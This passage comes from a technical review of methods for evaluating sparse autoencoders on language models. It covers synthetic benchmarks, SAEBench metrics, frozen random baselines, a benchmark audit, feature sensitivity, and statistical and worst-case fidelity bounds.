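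One-pass encoders do have an amortisation gap, but replacing them to close it helps only if the extra accuracy comes from finding the right atoms. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post by one of the benchmark's developers, suggests that a small correction can help. Claude Opus 4.6 ran experiments on the benchmark largely by itself and proposed an encoder that makes one pass, encodes the residual, adds 0.3 times the result to its pre-activations and selects the active atoms again. Together with several changes to training, this raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the supervised classifiers, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. With more than three rounds of correction, explained variance rose but the atoms matched the true features less well.

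The MCC may not be able to go much higher at this size. When the developer supplied the true firings of 4,096 features and trained only the decoder, the MCC was about 0.87. The true directions would score 1, so training must have moved the atoms away from them to reduce the error. This is expected under hedging, since an atom for a parent can absorb some of the error from children that have no atoms of their own.

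### How far the results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because a design that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly is unlikely to work on a real network. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that adding realistic correlations to their data would only make recovery harder. Both arguments assume that artificial data are no harder than real activations in other respects, and nobody knows whether that is true. Random feature directions could make artificial data harder, because training may arrange a network's features so that those that occur together interfere less. The arrangement can matter, since Engels and colleagues' method of splitting the residual did not work as expected on random directions.

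A failure on artificial data is enough to refute a general claim. The experiment with 3,200 features shows that a dictionary can have an explained variance of 0.7 at the correct L0 and still have the wrong atoms. The 7–9% recovery rate in that experiment may not hold for dictionaries trained on language models.

Methods that succeed on synthetic data may do less well on language models. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artefact of their simplified data, because versions of TopK with partly random weights remained competitive with the fully trained one on Gemma 2 2B. The improved encoder from the autonomous experiments seems to fail on language models at the setting that worked best on the benchmark, and the developer suspects that much of the gain came from tuning to one synthetic data set. Nelson and colleagues' five-step design was almost perfectly consistent between runs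 on synthetic data, but not on Pythia-160M.

The best evidence that SynthSAEBench resembles real activations is that it reproduces several known patterns, including the gap between SAEs and supervised classifiers and the contrast between Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed the benchmark when these patterns were already known, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting something new would be. They also varied the correlations, frequencies and depth of the hierarchy, and the main ranking stayed the same, except that ordinary L1 SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely.

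All these generators assume that an activation is a sparse sum of directions, so a perfect score on their data would not show that a language model's activations have this form. For example, the data cannot include a feature that lies on a circle. No later layers use the artificial activations, so these tests also cannot show whether a method finds features under the working definition, which requires that the network represents *and uses* them.

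### Real networks with partly known features

Networks trained on board games are a compromise, because their activations are real and the state of the board supplies a list of likely features. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small transformers, one trained on lists of chess moves and one on lists of Othello moves. Neither was given the board position, but linear classifiers can recover it from their activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each network and scored them against lists of board properties. The chess list had 768 entries for which piece stands on which square, plus strategic properties such as pins.

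The *coverage* score averages the best F1 that any single atom achieves for each property. *Board reconstruction* allows several atoms to share a property. It selects atoms that detect a property with at least 95% precision on 1,000 games, predicts the property whenever any of them fires, and measures F1 on another 1,000 games. Suppose an atom fires only when there is a knight on f3 and the king has castled, and so fires in 30% of the positions with that knight. As a detector of the knight, it has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.46. If other atoms detect the knight in the remaining positions, board reconstruction can still be perfect.

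Some atoms precisely detected meaningful properties, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many others reflected surface details, such as particular tokens in the list of moves. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both scores depend on researchers' preconceptions. For Othello, they define pieces as black and white, although linear classifiers work far better with the labels "mine" and "yours". A dictionary that exactly matched the network's own features could therefore score badly.

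Results from board games may also not apply to language models, because the codes for board-game networks are much less sparse. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in an Othello network with 128 dimensions, the average number of active atoms (L0) in late MLP layers was close to 128, though its dictionary training was probably not optimal. When about as many atoms are active as there are dimensions, sparsity does little to determine the code.

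Handmade dictionaries, also from 2024, allow a similar comparison inside a language model, on the task of identifying which of two people receives something. They also depend on a list of features chosen in advance, so an SAE that divides the same information differently may score poorly against them without having lost any of it.

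## Tests on real models without known features

Without a list of true features, researchers score a language model's dictionary on properties a good dictionary should have. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight such scores and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

### What the scores measure

*Automated interpretability* measures how well a short description predicts when an atom fires. A language model reads passages that activate the atom and writes the description. A language model judge then reads the description and new passages, some that activate the atom and some chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy.

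An explanation can score well even if it is much too broad. Suppose an atom fires only on passages about algebra, and its description is "mathematics". If the test has 50 activating passages and 50 random ones, and one of the random ones is about geometry, the judge gets 99 out of 100 right. The atom doesn't fire on most mathematics, but the test rarely shows this because few random passages are about mathematics.

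*Sparse probing* starts from a concept with labelled examples, such as positive and negative sentiment. Researchers compare each atom's average coefficient on the two groups, keep the $k$ atoms that differ most, and train a linear classifier on those coefficients alone. Karvonen and colleagues focus on $k=1$, where high accuracy means a single atom is enough to identify the concept.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* (2024), tests whether different atoms represent different concepts. Researchers train one classifier per class, for example one per profession. They then set the atoms most relevant to one class to zero and measure how much each classifier's accuracy drops. The score is the drop for that class minus the average drop for the others. If zeroing the "nurse" atoms lowers the "nurse" classifier's accuracy by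 0.35 and the others' by an average of 0.05, the score is 0.30.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) is similar but starts from a biased classifier, such as one trained to recognise doctors on data where all the doctors are men. Researchers set the atoms most associated with gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier then identifies the profession.

TPP and SCR change the activations, but they measure the effect on classifiers the researchers trained. The language model does not run on the altered activations, so neither score shows that its behaviour would change.

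*RAVEL*, a test by Huang and colleagues (2024), runs the model with edited activations. To make the model treat Paris as a Japanese city, for example, researchers encode the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and train a mask that selects which coefficients to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They decode the result, put it back into the network and let the model continue the text. The *cause* score measures how often the target attribute, here the country, changes. The *isolation* score measures how often other attributes, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

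By this definition, 0.5 is a more sensible baseline than 0. An edit that changes nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, while an edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect has a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0, so both average 0.5.

The other scores are the loss recovered, an absorption rate, and an unlearning test. The unlearning test sets the activations of atoms that fire on biology text to negative values and measures whether the model gets worse at biology questions while keeping its other knowledge.

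In the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction does not reliably improve performance on other tests. They note that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

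A good score means more if a dictionary that could not learn properly does worse. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs with some of their parts fixed at random values:

- *Frozen decoder*: the atoms are random directions that never change, and the encoder trains normally.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weight rows are random directions that never change, and only the firing thresholds and the atoms train.
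- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, and the encoder trains normally.

The best baseline on each test came close to the fully trained SAE. The baseline scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one atom, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

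However, no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The probing result comes from a frozen decoder and the RAVEL result from a soft-frozen one. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active atoms on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, all initialized with uniformly random directions. The second column gives the largest component that a unit-length atom can have perpendicular to its starting direction.

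| Design | Freedom to move | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
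| Frozen encoder | 1 | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

(Drawing the frozen decoder's random directions to match the covariance of real activations raised its probing score to 0.692, which is the source of the 0.69 above.)

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when atoms fire, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a constrained decoder have a trained encoder, so their good scores show that these two tests barely depend on the directions of the atoms. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline, and it did noticeably worse, with only about 30% of its atoms scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. In probing, where guessing gives 0.5, it kept about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. That is still a lot for random weights, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of atoms will correlate with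 almost any concept by luck.

RAVEL does depend on the atoms' directions, because it decodes the edited code. The frozen decoder kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over the 0.5 baseline. But on layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and a layer of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, so matching them there means little.

The soft-frozen version did best at editing, and it is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 atoms can reach a given feature's direction is below $10^{-315}$. This bound applies to exact alignment, but an atom can be useful without it. In 2,304 dimensions, a random atom starts nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. The closest of the 73,728 random directions would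 have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the feature.

In the table, letting atoms move slightly, while keeping a cosine of 0.95 with their starting directions, raised the RAVEL score from 0.562 to 0.681, most of the way to the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues instead emphasise how little the probing and editing scores change between 0.80 and 0.95, which they take as evidence that the tests are insensitive to learning. The probing results support this. For editing, the jump between no movement and slight movement suggests that the learned part of each atom contributes substantially to the score.

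Fully trained SAEs may also rely on small movements of their atoms early in training. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, even though most of its atoms were still close to their random starting directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on each baseline, with three seeds per design. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for one-atom probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't show that the designs are equally good. They present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing them on each test.

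### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control randomises the network and leaves the SAE unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, as evidence that SAEs find features even in networks with no learned structure. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise obtained good explanation scores on a GPT-2 with random weights.

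The structure of text itself helps explain these results. A random network still gives similar activations to repeated occurrences of a word, so an SAE can learn an atom that fires on that word, and a judge can predict the atom's activity from a correct description. But the network has learned no behaviour that depends on the word's meaning. An interpretability score therefore partly measures patterns in the text, and the score on a random network roughly indicates how much.

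### An audit of the benchmark

Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, audited six of its scores in 2026, including *sae-probes*, a newer version of sparse probing. He repeated each test on the same SAE with different seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with ground truth on SynthSAEBench, whose features are known. For the last check, he built synthetic versions of probing, TPP and SCR and applied them to 35 trained SAEs, three deliberately damaged dictionaries, and a perfect dictionary made from the true features.

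The table gives the main results. The second column is the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise. The third is the score's rank correlation with the MCC, which measures how closely atoms match true features. A dash means the audit has no such comparison. The last column shows whether the score could distinguish four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting.

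| Test | Average score | Reliable difference | Correlation with truth | Separates similar SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one atom | 0.763 | 0.004 | – | Slightly |
| Sparse probing, one atom | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 | No |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | – | Slightly |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | – | No |
| SCR, 10 atoms removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | No |
| SCR, 500 atoms removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | No |
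| TPP, 500 atoms removed | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 | No |

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six. It uses 113 data sets, compared with five in ordinary sparse probing, and tunes its classifiers more carefully. Ordinary sparse probing scores follow the ground truth reasonably well but reach their maximum too early. When the classifier could use 16 atoms, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, although the SAEs differed widely in how well their atoms matched those features.

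RAVEL and automated interpretability give repeatable results, but nobody has checked them against known features, so they may consistently measure the wrong thing. Neither works on synthetic activations, because RAVEL needs a language model to edit and automated interpretability needs real text.

TPP and SCR both failed, and Chanin recommends using neither. At its standard setting, which removes ten atoms, TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with the MCC and −0.69 with the F1 score. It tracked the truth better on features that the dictionary was too small to have atoms for, which should have been a negative control. When researchers remove 500 atoms, both TPP and SCR scores fall as an SAE trains, as if an untrained SAE were better. Even at its standard setting, SCR gave the perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

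These findings weaken some earlier results. TPP and SCR were two of the five tests that Matryoshka SAEs won on SAEBench. In the comparison with frozen baselines, the probing gap was 0.03, but the smallest difference that one-atom probing can reliably detect between two single runs is 0.035.

Even the better tests are poor guides to small design choices. Chanin trained each of the four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds. On several scores, including one-atom sparse probing, a different SAE came out best for each seed. The rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs were very different but only 0.08 when they were similar. Squared error separated SAEs more clearly than any of these tests, but it can favour dictionaries with the wrong atoms.

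### Aligned atoms that never fire

A successful probe shows that an atom correlates with a concept, not that the network uses the atom's direction. Geometry is not enough either. Researchers often count a feature as recovered if some atom has a high cosine similarity with it. The cosine describes the atom's direction in the decoder, but the encoder determines when the atom fires. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined how far the two can come apart. In his toy network, which represents 22 features in eight dimensions, he trained a good TopK SAE with four active atoms and a poor one with 13. He matched each feature to the atom with the largest *absolute* cosine and then ran three tests:

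1. Present the feature alone and record how often the matched atom fires.
2. Set the atom's coefficient to zero and compare the change in that feature's output with the average change in the others (*ablation*).
3. With the feature absent, add the atom's direction and make the same comparison (*steering*).

In the good SAE, all 22 features matched an atom with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, but two of those atoms never fired when their feature was present. In the poor SAE, the same was true of three of the 18 matched atoms. The absolute cosines of these five pairs ranged from 0.986 to 0.9998.

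The preprint's headline figure of 77% is misleading. It refers to 17 of 22 pairs in an earlier run of the poor SAE, and Bal reports a cosine above 0.90 for only one of those 17.

All five cases had the same cause. The network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, $f$ and $-f$. If the SAE has an atom along $f$, the activation $-f$ gives that atom a negative pre-activation, which the ReLU sets to zero. The atom therefore never fires for the second feature, even though its absolute cosine with that feature is 1. Removing the atom from the code changes nothing because its coefficient is already zero, but subtracting its direction from an activation increases the second feature. In Bal's tests, steering with the correct sign moved the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as the others.

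Researchers can avoid much of this problem by keeping track of signs. When codes are nonnegative, an atom pointing the opposite way is not a match, and an ordinary signed cosine would have rejected all five pairs. It is harder to avoid cases where an atom points the right way but TopK selects other atoms instead. The rerun produced only one borderline case of this, which appeared on one operating system but not on another.

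The example shows that ablation and steering test different properties. An atom can fire when a feature is present, which is what monitoring requires, without producing the right effect when used for steering. An atom can also produce the right effect without firing when the feature is present.

Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts. He estimated each concept's direction as the difference between the mean activations on eight positive and eight negative prompts. Only seven concepts had an atom whose absolute cosine with the estimated direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven atoms never fired. With so few cases, the true share of matching atoms that never fire could be anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%. Removing an atom typically changed the predictions of its own concept's words only 1.6 times as much as those of other concepts' words, compared with about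 134 times in the toy network's good SAE.

One atom was the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This atom may respond to many unrelated things, or the estimated directions may share some irrelevant component. Bal leaves both possibilities open.

### Atoms that fire on only some of the right texts

An atom can also fire in some of the right contexts but miss many others. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for this by giving a language model 15 passages that activate an atom and asking for ten new ones with the same properties. The atom's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The method uses no written description of the atom, so a vague explanation cannot lower the score.

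In a test of 2,061 atoms from a public dictionary of about a million atoms for Gemma 2 2B, most were sensitive, but interpretability scores did not reliably identify the exceptions. Of the 1,347 atoms that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

Ten passages give only a rough estimate of any one atom's sensitivity. If every atom had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 of the 1,347 would score at or below one-half by chance. Almost never would even one score at or below one-fifth, so chance does not explain the 23 worst cases.

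Poorly written passages do not seem to explain the failures. Human raters compared passages with an atom's real examples, without knowing whether each passage had activated the atom. They judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate it indistinguishable from the examples, and 83% of those that did activate it.

These figures probably understate the problem for the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded rare atoms and atoms that stopped firing on shortened examples, together 79% of those they had sampled. The new passages also imitate text on which the atom already fires. If absorption stops a "starts with S" atom from firing on "short", the passages may never include that word. In seven kinds of SAE, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, so adding atoms to cover more features may make each atom a less reliable detector.

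When an explanation fails, the fault may lie with the atom or with the language model that wrote the explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool to separate these causes. It distinguishes four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Source | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | SAE | Two atoms divide one concept with no meaningful boundary between them |
| Noisy activation | SAE | The atom fires on passages with nothing in common |
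| Missed syntax | Explanation | The passages share a surface pattern, such as a suffix, that the explanation omits |
| Missed context | Explanation | The passages share a topic or tone that the explanation omits |

A single score is not enough to tell these apart, so Kim and colleagues use explanations from three language models and three scores. If a judge can use an explanation to pick out the right passages but not the right words within them, the explanation has probably captured the topic but missed a pattern in the words. Detecting incoherent splitting requires comparing pairs of atoms, because each atom may look sensible by itself. For example, two atoms in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B both fire on tokens that start with "sta".

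Agreement between language models does not guarantee a correct answer, since models with similar training may make the same mistake. The tool therefore sends selected cases to experts and trains a classifier on their decisions to predict labels for the rest of the 16,384 atoms.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Another way to judge a dictionary is to compare it with a simpler method on a practical task. SAEs have had mostly disappointing results on such tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAE codes help to predict properties of the input, such as whether it contains a dangerous instruction. They chose conditions in which good features should help, including scarce training data and mislabelled examples, but the SAEs gave no advantage. Chanin reports that classifiers built on SAE codes did worse than logistic regression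 on the activations, including when the test data differed from the training data.

*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that SAEs were worse for steering than both prompting and difference-in-means. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs, including on a safety-related probing task, and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. But it released a second public collection, Gemma Scope 2, later that year.

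These comparisons all involve concepts that someone can label, which favours supervised methods. They provide less evidence about tasks without suitable labels.

SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues, is an example of such a task. Suppose that in the only available training data every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. A classifier for doctors will learn gender as well as profession, because the labels cannot separate the two. With an SAE, a person can read descriptions of the atoms the classifier relies on and remove those related to gender. The published experiments showed that this can work. Chanin's audit shows that SCR, an automated version of SHIFT, ranks dictionaries badly, but this does not mean that SHIFT itself fails.

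Tian and colleagues list other uses, such as noticing unexpected information in a model's activations, tracing circuits and exploring training data. These uses provide no labels for training a probe, so a fair comparison would be with other methods that need none, such as clustering, semi-NMF or an SAE with frozen parts. The frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues have been tested only on reconstruction, explanation, probing and editing, so it remains unclear how much of an SAE's value for discovery depends on what it learned.

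## Proved bounds on a decomposition's fidelity

A proof can bound the effect of a decomposition's errors, including on inputs nobody has tested, whereas test scores only measure how the dictionary performed on the inputs tested.

A *statistical guarantee* bounds an average over a distribution of inputs. It usually has a small stated chance of being wrong because it relies on a random sample. A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every input in a specified set. If using reconstructions ruins a model's predictions on one input in 10,000 and changes nothing else, a statistical guarantee would hardly be affected, but a worst-case guarantee over a set containing that input would have to allow for the full damage. A worst-case guarantee doesn't apply to inputs outside its set, and it is often loose because the proof must allow for every combination of values it can't rule out, including many that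 never occur.

### A certificate for the average loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a statistical guarantee for SAEs. They replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and use the loss of this altered model, the *proxy*, to bound the original model's loss.

The loss of a 32-token sequence is its cross-entropy, measured here in bits. Cross-entropy can be arbitrarily large, and the proof needs a bounded loss, so they mix every predicted probability $p$ with a uniform guess over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

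$$\tilde p = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

The smoothed loss always lies in an interval of width $\Delta = \log_2\!\big(1 + (1-\alpha)V/\alpha\big)$. The derivation then has three steps:

1. The model's average loss $R(M)$ is at most the proxy's average loss plus the *reconstruction-loss gap* $\varepsilon$, which is the average absolute difference between the two models' losses on a sequence.
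2. Calibration text supplies a *pool* of atoms, containing every atom that is active somewhere in that text. A restricted proxy $h$ may use only these atoms. It differs from the full proxy only on sequences that call for an atom outside the pool. If these are a fraction $\eta$ of all sequences (the *support mismatch*), the restriction changes the average loss by at most $\Delta\eta$.
3. The true averages are unknown, so the certificate uses estimates from $N$ new, independent sequences. Hoeffding's inequality says that the true average of a quantity with range $w$ exceeds its sample average by more than $w\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta')/(2N)}$ with probability at most $\delta'$.

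Dividing the total failure probability $\delta$ equally among the three estimates gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(M) \le \hat R(h) + \hat\varepsilon + \Delta\,(\hat\eta + 2s_1 + s_2)$$

where hats mark sample averages, $s_1$ is the square root of $\ln(3/\delta)/(2N)$, and $s_2$ is the square root of $\ln(6/\delta)/(2N)$. (The 6 appears because they use a two-sided inequality for the gap.)

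For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and $\alpha = 0.01$, $\Delta$ is about 22.25 bits. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the two square roots are 0.0143 and 0.0155, so the sampling terms add up to

$$22.25 \times (2 \times 0.0143 + 0.0155) \approx 0.98 \text{ bits}$$

The experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$, which reduces $\Delta$ to 15.62 bits and the sampling terms to 0.69. With such heavy smoothing, a correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of almost 1 bit, and no prediction can have a loss above 16.6 bits. A bound on this smoothed loss is therefore not a bound on ordinary cross-entropy.

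The table gives the results in bits, with certificates based on 10,000 sequences.

| | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | Gemma-2B, layer 12 | Llama-3-8B, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's measured loss | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
| Restricted proxy's measured loss | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
| Certificate | 8.28 | 7.72 | 7.92 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.97 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of uniform guessing. All three certificates meet this weak standard. However, the certificates bound the original model's loss, and tighter bounds on that loss don't require an SAE. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to Llama's loss gives 5.50 bits instead of 7.92. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and say they aim to test whether a bound obtained through the SAE can still be useful.

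An intermediate step of the proof is more informative about the dictionary. For Llama, the measured gap is 0.92 bits and the sampling term is 0.26 bits, so the true average gap is at most 1.18 bits with high probability. Even this bound understates the changes to single predictions, because increases and decreases in the correct token's log-probability partly cancel within a sequence. The size of this change averaged 1.40 bits per token.

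### Later layers are easier to certify in Llama

In Llama-3-8B, the result depends strongly on which layer the SAE replaces. The last column of the table below shows what the certificate would be with unlimited data if the measured terms stayed the same.

| Layer | Proxy's loss | Gap | Same most likely token as the model | Certificate with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 1% | 26.3 |
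| 12 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 15% | 19.3 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 18% | 17.0 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 36% | 12.5 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 47% | 10.7 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 67% | 7.2 |

No amount of data would bring layers 4 to 16 below uniform guessing. Layer 20 is well below that level, although the proxy and the model disagree about the most likely next token almost two-thirds of the time.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that reconstructions in early layers do more damage within a layer or two of the replacement than reconstructions in later layers, and that the layers that follow amplify this damage more. The pattern is weak in GPT-2 Small. Some of the damage in Llama may also come from the test, which keeps 64 active atoms per activation although the Llama SAEs were trained with 192.

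The certificate applies only to the distribution the sequences were drawn from, here English web text. The certificates stayed below uniform guessing when random tokens replaced 15% of the text, but not when the sequences were entirely random tokens.

### A meaningless code that passes

A dictionary can have a good certificate even if none of its atoms is meaningful. For GPT-2 Small, the coordinate axes and their negatives form a dictionary of 1,536 atoms in 768 dimensions. If up to 768 atoms can be active at once, reconstruction is exact, so the gap is zero and the proxy's loss equals the model's. If every atom is also active somewhere in the calibration text, the support mismatch is zero too. The certificate is then 7.19 + 0.69 = 7.88 bits, better than the trained SAE's 8.28.

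The experiments would exclude this dictionary because they allow only 64 active atoms, but the theorem has no term for sparsity. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also derive a more conservative certificate that holds for every pool of the same size at once. It adds the logarithm of the number of such pools to one of the sampling terms, which raises the trained SAE's certificate to 10.42 bits. The meaningless dictionary's certificate stays at 7.88 bits because its pool contains all the atoms and is the only pool of that size.

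In a further test, they randomly reassigned each code's coefficients to other atoms. The gap grew substantially for all three models, so reconstruction depends on which atoms receive the coefficients. They point out that an uninterpretable dictionary could be just as sensitive. For example, a dictionary made of the coordinate axes would be, because shuffling an activation's coordinates usually gives a very different vector.

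### Bounds for every point in a set

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give a worst-case guarantee for SAEs and transcoders. They use *reachability analysis*, which computes a region certain to contain every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs.

Ladner and Althoff verify each layer separately on its own box of activations. They run a sample of paraphrases of a sentence, record the activation of one target word at each layer, and take the smallest box $\mathcal H$ containing that layer's activations, with an interval for every coordinate. Ideally, the input set would cover every paraphrase. For each word, one could take the smallest convex region containing the embeddings of its synonyms, combine these regions, and follow the resulting set through the network, but current verifiers can't do this for a whole language model.

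To compare a transcoder with the MLP it replaces, they build a *difference network*, which feeds the same activation to both and subtracts the outputs. For an SAE, it subtracts the reconstruction from the activation itself. The replacement is *δ-equivalent* to the original on $\mathcal H$ if no coordinate of the difference ever exceeds $\delta$ in size (here an error, not a probability). For an SAE, this means

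$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{for every } x \in \mathcal H$$

A one-dimensional example shows how the verifier works and why its bounds are loose. Let an SAE reconstruct $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, for $x$ between 0 and 2. The error is $x$ up to 0.5 and then stays at 0.5, so the smallest valid $\delta$ is 0.5. Bounding the two parts separately puts $x$ between 0 and 2 and the reconstruction between 0 and 1.5, which only shows that $\delta = 2$ is enough. The verifier does better by enclosing the ReLU between two parallel lines:

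$$0.75(x-0.5) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) \;\le\; 0.75(x-0.5) + 0.375$$

Subtracting these lines from $x$ cancels most of the dependence on $x$ and gives $\delta = 0.875$. If $x$ only ranges from 1 to 2, the ReLU is always on and the bound is exactly 0.5. The bounds are therefore much tighter on small boxes than on large ones, where many atoms are on for some points and off for others.

The verifier gives an upper bound on the smallest valid $\delta$, and an attack that searches the box for the largest error gives a lower bound. On GPT-2, both bounds rise in later layers, so the increase is not entirely due to the verifier's looseness. For the SAE at layer 1, typical verified errors were below 1. Verifying one layer for one sentence took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

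TopK makes verification harder because whether an atom is active depends on all the others. In an SAE with 131,072 atoms for Llama 3.2 1B, replacing one word with a synonym left 5,336 atoms at layer 1 that might or might not be active. Full rephrasing left 131,037. For full rephrasing, the median verified error was about ten times the largest error the attack typically found.

### Paraphrases and the most active atoms

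Ladner and Althoff also measured whether the 20 most active atoms stay the same, using the support overlap of the two top-20 lists as the score. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Model and replacement | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
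| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that the two lists share about 11 of their 20 atoms, and 0.13 means about five.

These figures are for the worst point that an attack found inside each box, and that point need not be the activation of any sentence. In hundreds of dimensions, a box around a few activations contains many combinations of coordinates that no paraphrase produces. In the leading example, the sentence asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and the box covers changes such as "somebody" for "someone". Four of the eight most active atoms on "culture" concerned biology. The attack found a point in the box where none of the four was still in the top eight, but this does not show that writing "somebody" would push them out.

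A change in the top atoms may also be correct. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, so the top atoms of a faithful dictionary should sometimes change too.

To prove that an atom stays in the top 20, the verifier computes the range of every atom's pre-activation over the box. The proof succeeds if fewer than 20 other atoms have a maximum at or above this atom's minimum. For the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6, only two or three of the original top 20 pass this test, even after retraining. The other 17 or so may still stay in the top 20, because the test uses every competitor's maximum, and the competitors may not all reach their maxima at the same point.

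### Training for verification

Ladner and Althoff then fine-tuned this SAE with a loss that also penalises the size of the verifier's error region. The verified error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active atoms on unchanged sentences fell from 74 to 14.

The improvement is large, but the bound is still weak. After retraining, the median verified error in the worst coordinate was about 50, for boxes with a median radius of only 0.7. Retraining also made the SAE less accurate close to the original inputs. The median verified error rose from 11 to 30 in boxes of radius 0.01, although it fell from 320 to 95 in boxes of radius 0.1.

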